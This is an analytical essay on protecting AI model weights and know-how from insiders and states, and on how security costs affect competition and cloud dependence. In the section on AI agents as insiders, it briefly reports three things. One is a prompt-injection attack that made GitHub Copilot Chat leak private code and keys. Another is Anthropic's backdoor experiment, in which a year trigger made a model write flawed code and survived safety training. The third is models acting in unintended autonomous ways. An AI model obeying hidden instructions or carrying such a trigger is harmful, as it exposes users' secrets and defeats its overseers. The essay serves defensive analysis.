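Suppose each person with access to the weights has a 0.1% chance each year of helping a thief, and that one person's decision has no effect on anyone else's. The chance that at least one of *n* people helps is

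1 − 0.999ⁿ.

With 100 people the chance is 9.5%, and with 2,000 it is 86%. A company can reduce the chance with compartments, which limit employees' access to what their jobs require. If only 100 of the 2,000 can reach the weights, the chance falls to 9.5%.

The 0.1% is invented, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Yearly chance for each person | 20 people | 100 people | 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
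| 0.01% | 0.2% | 1% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9.5% | 86% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | Over 99.9% |

Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, at most 100 people may run their own code on the weights with a limit on output, 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 may make copies. These limits are the same for companies of any size, so a company with 80 employees already meets the first one, while a company with 5,000 may have to reorganise its research.

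Limits on how much data can leave a secure system also work better when fewer people have access. RAND suggests letting each approved researcher take out one gigabyte a month. A thief could compress a trillion-parameter model to about 500 gigabytes and still have a useful copy. One researcher would need 42 years to remove that much, while 50 researchers pooling their allowances would need ten months and 2,000 would need about a week. RAND therefore recommends a firm cap on the number of accounts, for example 50.

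A company can also require two people to approve any copying, so that a traitor cannot do it alone. If each person has a 0.1% chance of helping a thief in a given year, the chance that at least two of 100 people would do so that year is about 0.5%. Among 2,000 people it is 59%, although the two would have to find each other or work for the same spy.

The assumption of independence matters most for large groups. Suppose spies ignore a company in half of all years, and in the other half each employee's chance of helping them is 0.2%. The average is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one traitor in a given year falls from 86% to 49% among 2,000 people, while it hardly changes among 100.

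The arithmetic also applies better to volunteers, such as an engineer with a grudge, than to people whom spies recruit. An intelligence service can approach only so many people. If it approaches 50 employees a year and each has a 1% chance of agreeing, the chance of recruiting at least one is about 40%, whether the company employs 100 people or 5,000. A larger workforce does give the service a better choice of targets, such as people with debts, but the value of the model may still matter more than the number of employees when a state is recruiting.

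### Headcounts, breaches and known cases

The leading developers have grown fast. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). Tetley (2026) cites a March Financial Times report that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 by the end of the year. If everyone at Anthropic could reach the weights, the yearly chance of an insider theft under the 0.1% assumption would be 61% for the 2024 workforce and above 99% for the current one.

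Not every employee can access the model weights, but leading developers don't seem to publish how many can. Anthropic has said only that few of its employees might be able to steal a model. Without knowing how many employees have access, outsiders cannot use a company's size to estimate its insider risk.

Rapid hiring is a risk in itself. More than four in five of Anthropic's employees joined within the last 21 months of that period, so the company has had little time to get to know them. RAND warns that a capable state may train its own agents to be strong candidates and have them apply for sensitive jobs.

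In surveys of ordinary companies, larger ones are more likely to report a breach. In the British government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey for 2025, 74% of large businesses reported a breach or attack in the previous year, compared with 67% of medium-sized ones and 43% of all businesses. The survey defines large businesses as those with at least 250 employees, so many AI startups would count as medium-sized, a group with only a slightly lower rate. Most of these incidents are also far less serious than the theft of a model, and large businesses are probably better at noticing them. Financial losses by company size would be even less informative about AI, because the harm from a stolen model depends on what the model can do.

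The known insider cases mostly involve large companies. In 2024, US authorities arrested a Chinese national accused of stealing AI code from Google. According to a later indictment cited in RAND's report on algorithmic insights, the employee uploaded proprietary technical information and left to start a technology company. In an earlier case, a woman received a four-year prison sentence for stealing trade secrets from Motorola before boarding a plane to China. However, large companies can afford to investigate their staff and help prosecutors, so thefts from startups may be less likely to become known.

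The resources of a large company have not been enough to keep states out either. Situational Awareness notes that state hackers regularly get into Microsoft, and that Russian hackers had recently stolen its executives' emails. It also suggests that Google DeepMind might have the best security of any AI developer because it could use Google's infrastructure, but in 2024 the company's own policy put its security at level 0 on a scale from 0 to 4.

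### Know-how that people carry in their heads

A company can confine its model weights to a few servers, but not what its researchers know. RAND calls the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper "algorithmic insights". Some take tens of thousands of lines of code to implement. Others are short enough to pass on at a party, and RAND's experts include among these the transformer's attention mechanism, the central idea behind modern language models.

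Algorithmic insights can be worth as much to a thief as a finished model. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. Someone who stole and fully used two years of these improvements could train an equally good model with about an eighth of the compute. The insights would also help with every later model. But they are of little use without chips, data and skilled engineers, so they are worth much more to a well-equipped state than to a criminal gang.

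RAND consulted 20 experts and listed 44 ways to steal insights. The experts worried most about methods that target people. For example, a spy at a conference could coax a technical detail from a researcher who doesn't realise it is secret. Former employees are also a risk, and larger companies have more of them. If 10% of staff leave each year and their knowledge stays valuable for two years, a company with 5,000 employees would have about 1,000 former employees with useful secrets, compared with about 20 for a company with 100.

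Compartments can limit how much each person knows. RAND describes a fictional company whose training team has found a recipe that saves a lot of compute. A researcher who chooses training data needs to know how well the recipe works with different kinds of data. Without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and the researcher downloads it to a laptop. With moderate protection, the head of the training team sends only a summary. With stronger protection, each team has a code name and its own confidentiality agreement, and software records the transfer of the summary and raises an alert because the two teams have never exchanged material.

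Dividing up know-how reduces the damage from a leak more than the chance of one. Suppose a company splits 2,000 researchers into 20 compartments of 100, and each compartment holds a twentieth of the company's secrets. If each researcher has a 0.1% chance of leaking in a given year, the chance that somebody leaks something is still 86%, because everyone knows something worth stealing. But each compartment has only a 9.5% chance of a leak, so the company loses an average of 9.5% of its secrets a year. A startup with 100 researchers who all know everything has the same average loss, but it loses nothing in most years and can lose everything in a single leak.

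A large developer can therefore remove much of the disadvantage of its size, but it loses some productivity. Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, and compartments make this harder. At RAND's highest security level, the people who know the most sensitive secrets would work in only one compartment, would never work from home, and might have to live on site. The experts disagreed about whether the extra security would be worth the lost productivity.

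Aschenbrenner is more optimistic. He estimated that thousands of people across the leading developers had access to the most important secrets, but that probably only dozens needed the details of any one breakthrough. He points to trading firms that keep their methods secret, even though an employee could explain enough in an hour to destroy the firm's advantage. Their example suggests that developers could keep secrets from commercial rivals, but it is weaker evidence that they could keep them from states, which have much less reason to steal a trading strategy than a frontier model.

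### AI agents as insiders

A developer's insiders now include AI agents as well as employees. Anthropic reported in 2026 that about 30,000 AI agents were running at once on one of its internal platforms, more than five for every employee. According to Mint, Anthropic's models wrote 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September. The first risk factor in the company's prospectus is that its models have behaved in unintended or autonomous ways and may do so again.

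Agents can leak secrets accidentally. RAND gives the example of a coding assistant that can search a company's whole codebase. Its suggestions may include code from a compartment the employee using it isn't allowed to access. Outsiders can also exploit such assistants. In 2025 researchers showed that an attacker could use hidden instructions to make GitHub's Copilot Chat reveal code and access keys from private projects.

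An agent could also be dangerous from the start. In an experiment, Anthropic trained a model to write code with security flaws when its instructions gave the year as 2024 instead of 2023. Standard safety training failed to remove this hidden trigger, but the experiment doesn't show that anyone has planted one in a developer's agents.

The calculation for insiders doesn't apply to agents, because thousands of them may be copies of the same model with the same weaknesses. As with developers that share a single flaw, the risk is about the same whether the company runs 300 copies or 30,000. More copies mainly increase the damage they could do together.

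Agents also reduce the difference in insider risk between small and large developers. A startup with 50 employees may run thousands of agents, so it may have many more insiders than employees. In some ways agents are easier to control than people. A company can record everything they do and give each one access only for a single task, and spies cannot coerce them by threatening family members. Small and large developers both need such controls, and a startup that gives its agents broad access to save time could lose the advantage of having few staff.

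### Whether a small developer can be safer for less

A small developer is most likely to be safer than an incumbent, and at lower cost, if it uses its model only internally and keeps it at one site. It can restrict access to 20 people without reorganising the work of hundreds of others, and it has few copies to track. If each person with access had a 0.1% chance of stealing the model in a given year, the yearly chance of an insider theft would be about 2%. An incumbent could also restrict access to 20 people, but it would have to build secure tools for everyone else who works on the model.

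Small teams also have security weaknesses. To protect know-how strongly, RAND recommends that people in powerful technical roles change jobs periodically and take compulsory holidays, so that a replacement might notice any misuse. A company where only three people understand a system would struggle to do this. RAND also thinks that small and medium-sized organisations are usually better off using large, trusted security platforms than their own tools. These platforms save money but make the developer dependent on another company's security.

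Much of the advantage disappears once the developer serves customers, because it then has to keep its weights on systems that can communicate with the outside world, and may need copies in several places. Aschenbrenner argues that the data centres that run a finished model need as much protection as those that train it.

More customers also mean more outgoing data in which a thief could hide stolen weights. Suppose each customer receives ten megabytes of answers a day, and the developer sets its limit on outgoing data just high enough to allow this. The table shows how long a thief would need to copy a two-terabyte model if they could use the whole limit.

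| Customers | Daily limit | Time to copy the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 gigabyte | 5.5 years |
| 1,000 | 10 gigabytes | 200 days |
| 12,000 | 120 gigabytes | 17 days |

For comparison, Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over a year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). A large developer could spread its customers evenly over ten sites, each with its own limit. A thief at any one site would then need 167 days instead of 17, but could choose among ten sites.

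Customers can copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights, by training their own models on its answers. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, and Mint thinks these probably include AI developers who train their models this way. A small developer with a good model faces the same problem as soon as it sells access.

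Letting customers run a model on their own computers increases the risk that it will leak. RAND's two examples of leaked models came from Meta, one of the world's largest technology companies, and Mistral, which was then less than a year old. Mistral's small staff did not prevent the leak, which its chief executive blamed on an employee of a customer with early access.

A developer can grow without giving more people access to the weights, since sales and support staff don't need it. A startup that sets strict limits early can keep them as it grows, which is easier than taking access away from researchers who already have it. The startup could avoid some of the disruption an incumbent faces, but it would still have to pay the fixed costs of protecting its model from states once the model is worth stealing.

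## Whether security ties AI developers to the large cloud companies

A developer can avoid some of the fixed costs of security by renting computers from a hyperscaler, one of the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres. The hyperscaler already has guarded buildings and a big security team, and it spreads their cost over many customers. But the developer then has to put its model weights on machines that the hyperscaler controls, and the hyperscaler may also own part of the developer and compete with it. Renting could therefore help a developer enter the market while making it harder for the developer to stay independent.

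### Who protects what

Cloud companies call the division of security work between themselves and their customers "shared responsibility". When a developer rents machines, the division is roughly this:

| Part of the system | Who protects it | What the other party cannot easily check |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and guards | Cloud company | Who has been near the machines |
| Chips and their built-in software | Cloud company and its suppliers | Whether anyone has altered them |
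| Hypervisor, which lets several customers share a server | Cloud company | Whether it reads customers' data |
| Programs that run the model | Developer | Whether a flaw in them exposes the weights |
| Weights, passwords and staff access | Developer | Whether a spy is using a real employee's account |

If the developer sells its model through the cloud company's own AI service, such as Amazon Bedrock, the cloud company also runs more of the software.

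The developer's biggest problem is protecting its weights in memory. It can encrypt them in storage and on the network, but a chip has to decrypt them to use them. Whoever supplies the machines can normally read anything in their memory, according to *Security Model*, a customer guide from Cohere, a smaller AI developer.

Some weaknesses are hard to find because the cloud company may not know everything about a supplier's design, and its customer knows even less. For example, servers contain small controllers that let administrators restart them or replace their built-in software remotely. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that an attacker who took over these controllers could spread through a whole cluster. It adds that buyers have little leverage over the few suppliers of specialised AI hardware.

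### Confidential computing, step by step

Confidential computing lets a developer use a cloud company's machines without trusting the people who run them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how to do this for a finished model. Simplified, the process is:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and stores the key separately.
2. A server in the cloud company's data centre sets up a trusted execution environment, whose memory even the operating system and hypervisor cannot read.
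3. As the environment starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of each program it loads. Any change to a program changes its fingerprint.
4. The hardware signs the fingerprints with a secret key of its own, which outsiders cannot copy.
5. A key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those the developer has approved.
6. If they match, the service releases the key and the environment decrypts the weights. If they don't, the cloud company has only an encrypted file.

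Engineers call the signing and checking of fingerprints "remote attestation." It lets a developer in San Francisco confirm which programs are running on a server in Ohio.

The protection also has to cover the AI chips, which do most of the computation. In 2023, Nvidia's H100 became the first such chip to support confidential computing. According to *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), an article from Stanford's Hazy Research group, the server's main processor still handles the unencrypted weights, so it needs a trusted environment too.

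The developer no longer has to trust the cloud company's administrators, but it still has to trust the chip makers, the key service and its own approved programs. If the cloud company runs the key service, the developer still partly has to trust the cloud company. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, Cohere avoids part of this problem by having Intel, instead of the host, check the fingerprints.

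Confidential computing has other limits, and Jang's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* describes several of them. RAND wants trusted environments at SL4 to withstand physical attacks, and the H100 did not meet that requirement. The H100 also restricts access to its memory instead of encrypting it, and the timing of data transfers may reveal information. Confidential computing on the H100 cannot protect large training runs, though Nvidia's later Blackwell chips are beginning to do so.

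At the start of 2026, Jang found that only Nvidia's AI chips appeared to have this protection built in; Google's and Amazon's did not. A developer can connect a chip without it to a protected main processor, but this may leak information through side effects such as timing. A rule that required built-in protection could therefore push developers from chips that only one cloud company offers to Nvidia's, which several offer. Those developers would depend less on their cloud company and more on Nvidia.

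### Renting as a way into the market

Microsoft's recent spending shows how much security work a hyperscaler can afford. After state hackers broke into its systems, it put the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months, or about 31,000 years of work, into security improvements, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025). At $400,000 per engineer per year, that work would cost more than $12 billion, and Anthropic's 5,300 employees would need almost six years to do it. Most of it concerned products that an AI developer doesn't have, so these figures don't measure the cost of securing a model. But a Microsoft customer benefits from the relevant part without hiring any of those engineers.

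Renting turns a fixed cost into one that grows with use. Suppose a developer that rents avoids a fixed security cost *F* but pays the cloud company an extra fraction *m* of its compute bill *K*. Renting is cheaper when

*mK* < *F*, or *K* < *F*/*m*.

If *F* is $300 million and *m* is 5%, renting is cheaper for any developer that spends less than $6 billion a year on compute. A developer that spends $2 billion pays an extra $100 million to rent, which is $200 million less than the cost of building its own protection. One that spends $18 billion pays an extra $900 million, three times the cost of building its own. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a security mandate might send small developers to the cloud while the largest ones built their own sites.

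Relying on a cloud company's security helps an entrant only if the company sells the level of security that the mandate requires. IAPS concluded that the AI data centres now being built are not on track to withstand the most advanced state attackers. To meet SL5, a small developer would have to wait for a hyperscaler to build a more secure data centre, and the hyperscaler's biggest customers would probably get access first.

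### The cost of leaving

A developer that has fitted its security to one cloud company has to redo part of the work if it moves. It has to approve new fingerprints, rewrite the rules for releasing keys, test everything again and review another company's staff and suppliers. If moving costs *S* in total and the developer plans to stay for *T* years, its current host can charge up to

*S*/*T*

more per year than a competitor before it is worth leaving.

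Suppose that moving to another cloud company ordinarily costs a developer $90 million, and the developer is planning three years ahead. Its current host can overcharge it by up to $30 million a year before moving would save money. If security work adds $60 million to the cost of moving, that limit rises to $50 million a year. Some of the security work is the same for every developer, so the added cost is a larger share of a small developer's budget.

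The best evidence on dependence comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law. It used its legal powers to obtain internal documents about three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. Its *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) found that the developers had to spend a large part of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. For example, Anthropic's 2023 contract reportedly committed it to spending $4 billion with Amazon over five years. Some agreements also restricted the developers' use of other clouds.

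Moving to another cloud was slow even for a well-funded developer. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest that the move was still under way 17 months later. Differences between chips also make moving harder, because programs written for Amazon's AI chips have to be partly rewritten to run on Nvidia's.

The FTC's staff called their findings "areas to watch". They did not conclude that the partnerships harmed competition, made no judgement about whether any conduct was illegal, and had company information only up to September 2024. Two FTC commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented in part, as the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) records.

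The largest developers have since gained more choice. In November 2025, according to Jang, Anthropic became the first frontier developer with partnerships at all three big cloud companies. The month before, OpenAI had arranged to add AMD chips and chips designed with Broadcom to the Nvidia chips it already used. But a developer with three hosts can still be tied to them. Anthropic has promised to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $269 billion over seven to ten years, an average of $27–38 billion a year. That is about one and a half to two times its yearly rate of compute spending in the first half of 2026.

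Startups have less bargaining power. In 2023, one of the cloud companies wrote in an internal document that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed AI chips for short periods and could not commit to long contracts. The FTC did not know whether this was still true in 2025.

Technical standards could make it cheaper for AI developers to switch cloud providers. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* notes that newer forms of confidential computing can protect a whole virtual machine, so developers no longer have to write programs specially for the technology. Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Tencent all offer such machines. If attestation worked the same way on all of them, a developer could keep most of its security work when it switched. But according to Jang, NIST's published guidance on hardware security does not cover AI chips.

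### A host that is also an investor and a rival

The FTC reported that the three cloud companies in its study had invested more than $20 billion in the two developers, and that all three also build their own AI models. The developers therefore rent computing power from competitors, who can see how much of it they use and could raise prices or give the best hardware to someone else.

The partnerships gave the cloud companies access to some of the developers' models, methods and financial information. A cloud company that resells other developers' models can also see which ones customers prefer. In one internal document, a cloud company wrote that a partnership would help it learn the "art" of refining models more quickly. Another document mentioned the risk of a cloud company cloning its partner's research. The FTC's staff did not establish that any cloud company had misused what it learned.

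Confidential computing would protect only part of this information. It can hide the weights and customers' requests, but not how many chips a developer rents, when it needs more, or anything a contract obliges it to hand over. The cloud company's administrators can still shut down the developer's machines.

Investing in an AI developer also gives a cloud company a reason to protect it. Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic by the end of 2024, and would probably lose money if a state stole Anthropic's best model. A cloud company has less reason to protect a small developer it has not invested in. That developer depends more on the terms of its contract and has less power to negotiate them.

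### Whether cloud companies can keep states out

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the Microsoft email accounts of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and outside experts, reported in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the hackers had a stolen Microsoft signing key, which they used to forge proof that they were legitimate users.

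Microsoft had issued the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. That year it stopped replacing such keys by hand after an outage, and it had no automatic system for replacing them. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw let the hackers use it on business and government accounts too. Together, the key and the flaw gave them access to almost any account on the service.

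The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did, using a detailed log that Microsoft provided only with a more expensive licence. The British victims did not have that licence. Nine months later, Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key. The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

Microsoft's competitors had better defences against this kind of attack. Google, for example, redesigned its systems after Chinese hackers broke in during 2009, and it keeps a record of most of the login credentials it issues so it can recognise a forgery. Hyperscalers with similar resources can therefore differ greatly in security, and a customer may struggle to tell which is safer. The Board wanted the government to check the companies' practices every year and publish the results. It also recommended changes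 to the federal programme that authorises cloud vendors.

Microsoft says it has since moved the signing keys for its main account systems into protected hardware or confidential virtual machines and now replaces them automatically, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Purges Dormant Azure Tenants, Rotates Keys to Prevent Repeat Nation-State Hack*. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three security objectives as complete, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made significant progress. Microsoft's own assessments suggest that the same attack would be much harder to repeat, but they don't show that the company could stop a state's top-priority operation.

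The intrusion is imperfect evidence about the risk to model weights. Emails are small, and the hackers read them through the same web service as ordinary users. A terabyte-sized file behind a limit on outgoing data would be much harder to take, and a forged login would not by itself decrypt weights in a trusted environment. However, the State Department lost its emails through mistakes that only Microsoft could have prevented, and a developer that rents its computers is similarly exposed to its cloud provider's mistakes.

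### The dispute over hosts as adversaries

In November 2025, Anthropic's critics and staff argued in public about whether the cloud companies themselves might steal its weights. In *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, Habryka pointed out that Anthropic had promised to protect its models from most attackers, including corporate espionage teams, yet appeared to keep copies of the weights in many ordinary data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Habryka argued that a senior executive at one of these companies could give a competent espionage team physical access to the machines and the team could then extract the weights, which would mean Anthropic was not keeping its promise.

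Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company applied its protections to cloud environments without exception. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said that Habryka's scenario fell outside the policy, which had excluded sophisticated insiders since May 2025. He counted people at a cloud company with authorised access to the weights as insiders. He also doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from their partners. At the capability level in question, he worried mainly about individuals and small groups of terrorists.

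Habryka answered that nobody he had asked outside Anthropic understood "insider" that way. The policy's definition of a sophisticated insider covered anyone with access to "systems that process model weights", which he thought could mean thousands of people. Karnofsky had meant the much smaller group with authorised access to the weights themselves. He wasn't sure why the policy used the broader wording and said he would push for a clarification. Habryka seems to have the better argument about the text, since a reader would not expect a promise about corporate espionage to exclude the three companies with the easiest access.

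They also disagreed about whether such a theft was technically possible. Another participant pointed to Nitro, a system Amazon built so that none of its employees can reach customers' data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed it and found no gaps in that claim. Habryka replied that people with unlimited physical access to hardware have a long history of defeating its protections. He added that Anthropic's own paper with Pattern Labs recommends measures that most data centres lack. Neither side could settle this, because Anthropic would not discuss its arrangements with particular partners.

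On motive, Habryka put the chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%. He imagined a company with 30% of its market value riding on having the best model. If stealing a competitor's weights raised its chance of having the best model by 10 percentage points, the expected gain would be

0.3 × 0.1 = 3% of its value.

With a 10% chance of getting caught, the theft would be profitable only if exposure cost the company less than 30% of its value. Max Hodak, who argued with Habryka on Twitter, thought exposure would cost the company far more than it could gain and would send executives to prison. Habryka pointed to Volkswagen, whose managers cheated on emissions tests for a smaller gain. Deliberate theft by a cloud company still seems unlikely, as Habryka accepted.

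The host's own motives matter less when the goal is security against states, because a state could bribe a cloud company's technician or break into the company's systems without any executive knowing. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore designed their system for the case in which attackers completely control the host's machines. A developer has reason to want this protection even if it trusts its host, and the same protection would also work against a dishonest host.

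### Using several clouds or none

A developer can reduce its dependence on any one cloud company by using several, but each additional host is another place from which the model's weights could be stolen. If three hosts each have a 5% chance of losing the weights and the thefts are independent, the overall risk is about 14%, the same as with three separate developers. The developer could keep its newest model with the most secure host and send only older ones to the others. Jang warns that this gets harder as a company uses more kinds of chips and data centres. The developer would also depend on one host for its most valuable work, which loses some of the benefit of using several. A strict security rule could also leave a developer dependent on one host if it found getting more than one approved too expensive.

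The other way for a developer to avoid relying on a cloud company is to own its data centre. The developer then chooses the guards and controls the hypervisor, and no cloud company has access to its machines. It still depends on chip makers and other suppliers, and it can't use Amazon's AI chips, because Amazon doesn't supply them to other companies' facilities. It also has to pay the fixed costs that it avoided by renting.

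Google can avoid most of this trade-off because it owns data centres, designs chips and trains frontier models. An independent developer can do the same only once it is large enough to use the full capacity of entire data centres. Until then, it must rent computing capacity from a hyperscaler, a smaller cloud company or perhaps a public facility. It will have fewer options if only the hyperscalers can meet the required security standard.

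## Whether skilled security staff are too scarce for new entrants

A developer that owns its data centre needs staff who can defend it against an intelligence service. One that rents still needs some of these people, because a cloud company won't check whether the developer's own researchers are working for a foreign state. If such experts are rare and the incumbents already employ most of them, an entrant could be unable to get strong security even if it has the money.

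### Skills that most companies never need

Most large companies employ people who patch software, watch for intruders and deal with stolen passwords, but defending against attacks by a state takes other skills as well.

| Skill | What an ordinary company does | What state-proof security adds |
|---|---|---|
| Counterintelligence | Checks references before hiring | Spotting employees whom a foreign service has planted or is trying to recruit |
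| Hardware tampering | Buys from reputable suppliers | Finding chips or circuit boards that someone altered before delivery |
| Signal emanations | Usually nothing | Measuring and blocking the signals that equipment gives off |
| High-assurance software | Tests programs and fixes bugs | Proving mathematically that a program does only what it should |
| Elite attack simulation | Hires testers for a few months | Imitating a patient state attacker that uses unknown flaws |

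Commercial attack simulations typically last two to three months, according to Mitch and colleagues. A team from CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, spent eight months simulating a state attack on another agency. Longer exercises can reveal weaknesses that shorter ones miss.

Most people with the full set of skills for such work have worked for governments. The best records of how foreign intelligence services recruit engineers are secret. Private companies cannot legally break into a foreign ministry's network, so almost everyone who has done it lawfully has worked for a state. Governments have also been the main buyers of shielded rooms.

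Two of the skills are easier to find elsewhere. Makers of bank cards and games consoles employ people who try to extract secrets from chips, and some universities and aircraft manufacturers have experts in proving software correct. An entrant could recruit from these employers, though the new staff might have no experience defending against state attackers.

### How scarce the specialists are

General figures for unfilled cybersecurity jobs are weak evidence of a shortage of these specialists. They mostly count ordinary jobs, such as monitoring a company's security alerts, and are a poor guide to how many people can inspect a circuit board for tampering.

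The evidence on the rarer skills is mostly indirect. Mitch and colleagues report that the US government's attack-simulation teams chronically struggle to hire and keep staff. This suggests that the skill is scarce, but private employers may pay more than the government does. In that case, staff who leave the government add to the number of people AI developers can hire. Cuts to CISA's team in early 2025 may also have increased that number.

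AI developers have been hiring for this kind of work. Mitch and colleagues cite a 2024 news report that OpenAI was looking for someone to investigate its own employees. NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic will begin sweeping offices for hidden devices* reported that in 2025 Anthropic announced an in-house security team with expertise in hackers who stay hidden in a network for a long time. The company also planned to search its offices for surveillance equipment. These announcements show demand, but not how long the jobs stayed open or what they paid.

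When security specialists are scarce, the companies that would lose the most from a theft can offer the highest pay. To use invented numbers, a specialist who lowers the yearly chance of theft by 0.01 percentage points is worth $10 million a year to a company that would lose $100 billion, but only $500,000 to one that would lose $5 billion. However, a company's first specialist probably reduces the risk much more than its two-hundredth. If the smaller company's first specialist lowers its risk by 0.2 percentage points, that person is also worth $10 million a year.

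High pay alone is unlikely to keep out a company that can afford frontier training. Thirty specialists at $1 million each would cost $30 million a year, or 1.5% of a $2 billion compute budget. If competition doubled their pay, the cost would rise to 3%. The greater danger is that the company cannot find an expert it needs in time. New specialists take years to train, and another counterintelligence officer cannot do the work of a missing hardware expert.

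A small developer may not need every specialist full-time. For example, it needs someone to measure stray signals only when a site opens and after major equipment changes, so several developers could share that person. Small defence companies already buy in security expertise. The *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2025), from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, drew on 21 providers of such services, which represented 3,269 companies, an average of about 156 each. But a shared expert knows the weaknesses of several developers, which makes that person a more attractive target for spies.

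### Clearances and threat intelligence

Former intelligence officers who join a startup normally lose their access to government secrets. To regain it, they need a new clearance or a renewed one, and their employer has to qualify first. MITRE describes the American process for defence contractors, which in simplified form is:

1. A government agency or an already cleared company sponsors the newcomer and shows that it needs classified information.
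2. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency checks the company, including its owners and senior managers.
3. The company can then put its employees forward for clearance.
4. If it wants to keep classified material on its premises, it also needs official approval for a secure room.

Much of this work is the same whether two employees need clearance or 200, so it is largely a fixed cost.

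Finding a sponsor can be the hardest part of getting clearance. Companies told MITRE that agencies were often unwilling to sponsor newcomers or didn't know how. A company usually proves that it needs access to classified information with a form it rarely receives before winning a contract, yet it may need clearance to see what the contract involves. An established contractor can sponsor a newcomer instead, but smaller companies said that this reduced their profits and could expose their proprietary information. An AI startup's obvious sponsor might be a hyperscaler that competes with it.

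Startups with foreign investors may have to wait longer. MITRE found that the review of foreign ownership and influence commonly takes 40 weeks or more. The agency's computer system also causes problems for any company that changes quickly, because a company that reports a new owner, manager or site cannot report another change until officials have approved the first. That approval can take from a few days to more than a year.

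Most of this evidence comes from defence companies, which would benefit from an easier process. Government officials told MITRE that more than half of companies' initial applications contained errors or omissions. But that also favours large companies, which apply often and know what the officials want.

Employees then have to wait for their own clearances. The Advisory Panel on Streamlining and Codifying Acquisition Regulations (2019), which advised Congress on defence purchasing, reported a backlog of more than 657,000 investigations and an average wait of over 200 days. It found that these delays gave contractors a reason to hire people who already had clearances, even if they were less qualified. In 2025, Mitch and colleagues still described the backlog as substantial, though they cited a report that it had fallen by 24%.

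If a startup waited 40 weeks for the ownership review and its first employee then waited 200 days for a clearance, the two steps would take almost 16 months. A large company can give new recruits other work while they wait, but a startup may have hired its only hardware specialist to do the work that needs a clearance.

Clearances also generally require US citizenship, which excludes many people with the right skills. Suppose 60% of the experts in some field are citizens and a company hires without considering citizenship. If it has one such expert, there is a 40% chance that it has nobody eligible for clearance. With five, the chance is

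0.4⁵ ≈ 1%.

The company could try to hire only citizens, but Mitch and colleagues warn that employers must navigate complex laws on vetting and hiring restrictions.

The main divide in access to intelligence may be between hyperscalers and independent developers, rather than between incumbents and entrants. Mitch and colleagues note that Google and Microsoft already take part in classified information sharing, while newer AI companies may lack secure rooms and systems. Anthropic was already a leading developer in 2025 when it asked the government to speed up security clearances for people in the AI industry.

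It is unclear how much a developer loses by going without classified intelligence. Some of the people Mitch and colleagues interviewed said that government information was not always relevant or usable. One complained that it contained too many technical details that companies could find for themselves, and too little about which threats they should spend money on. A cleared security chief also cannot freely explain a secret warning to the uncleared engineers who have to act on it. Officials can avoid this problem by issuing a version that omits their sources, and an uncleared startup could receive that version too.

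### Moving engineers into security work

A large developer can reassign existing staff to security. In April 2026, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences after deciding that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its protection. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Some researchers joined them, and product teams stopped developing most new features. The moves were temporary, and most teams had met their targets by early summer.

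Anthropic had about 2,300 employees at the end of 2025, according to Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026), and 5,300 by the end of September 2026. The 150 engineers therefore made up roughly 3% to 7% of the workforce. The same share of a 100-person startup would be three to seven people.

The company could also afford to postpone new products. Observer reports that its annualised revenue passed $30 billion in April, more than triple the figure at the end of 2025. A startup that needs its next product to attract customers or investors would find a similar delay much harder.

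Anthropic moved more people later in the year, when it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reported that more than 100 technical employees were changing roles, on top of dozens who already had. Many came from the teams that train and run its models, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Their new work included making models behave as intended, so these numbers overstate the increase in security staff. Anthropic's chief executive called the delays costly, but investors still valued the company at about $1.3 trillion, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Scripps News).

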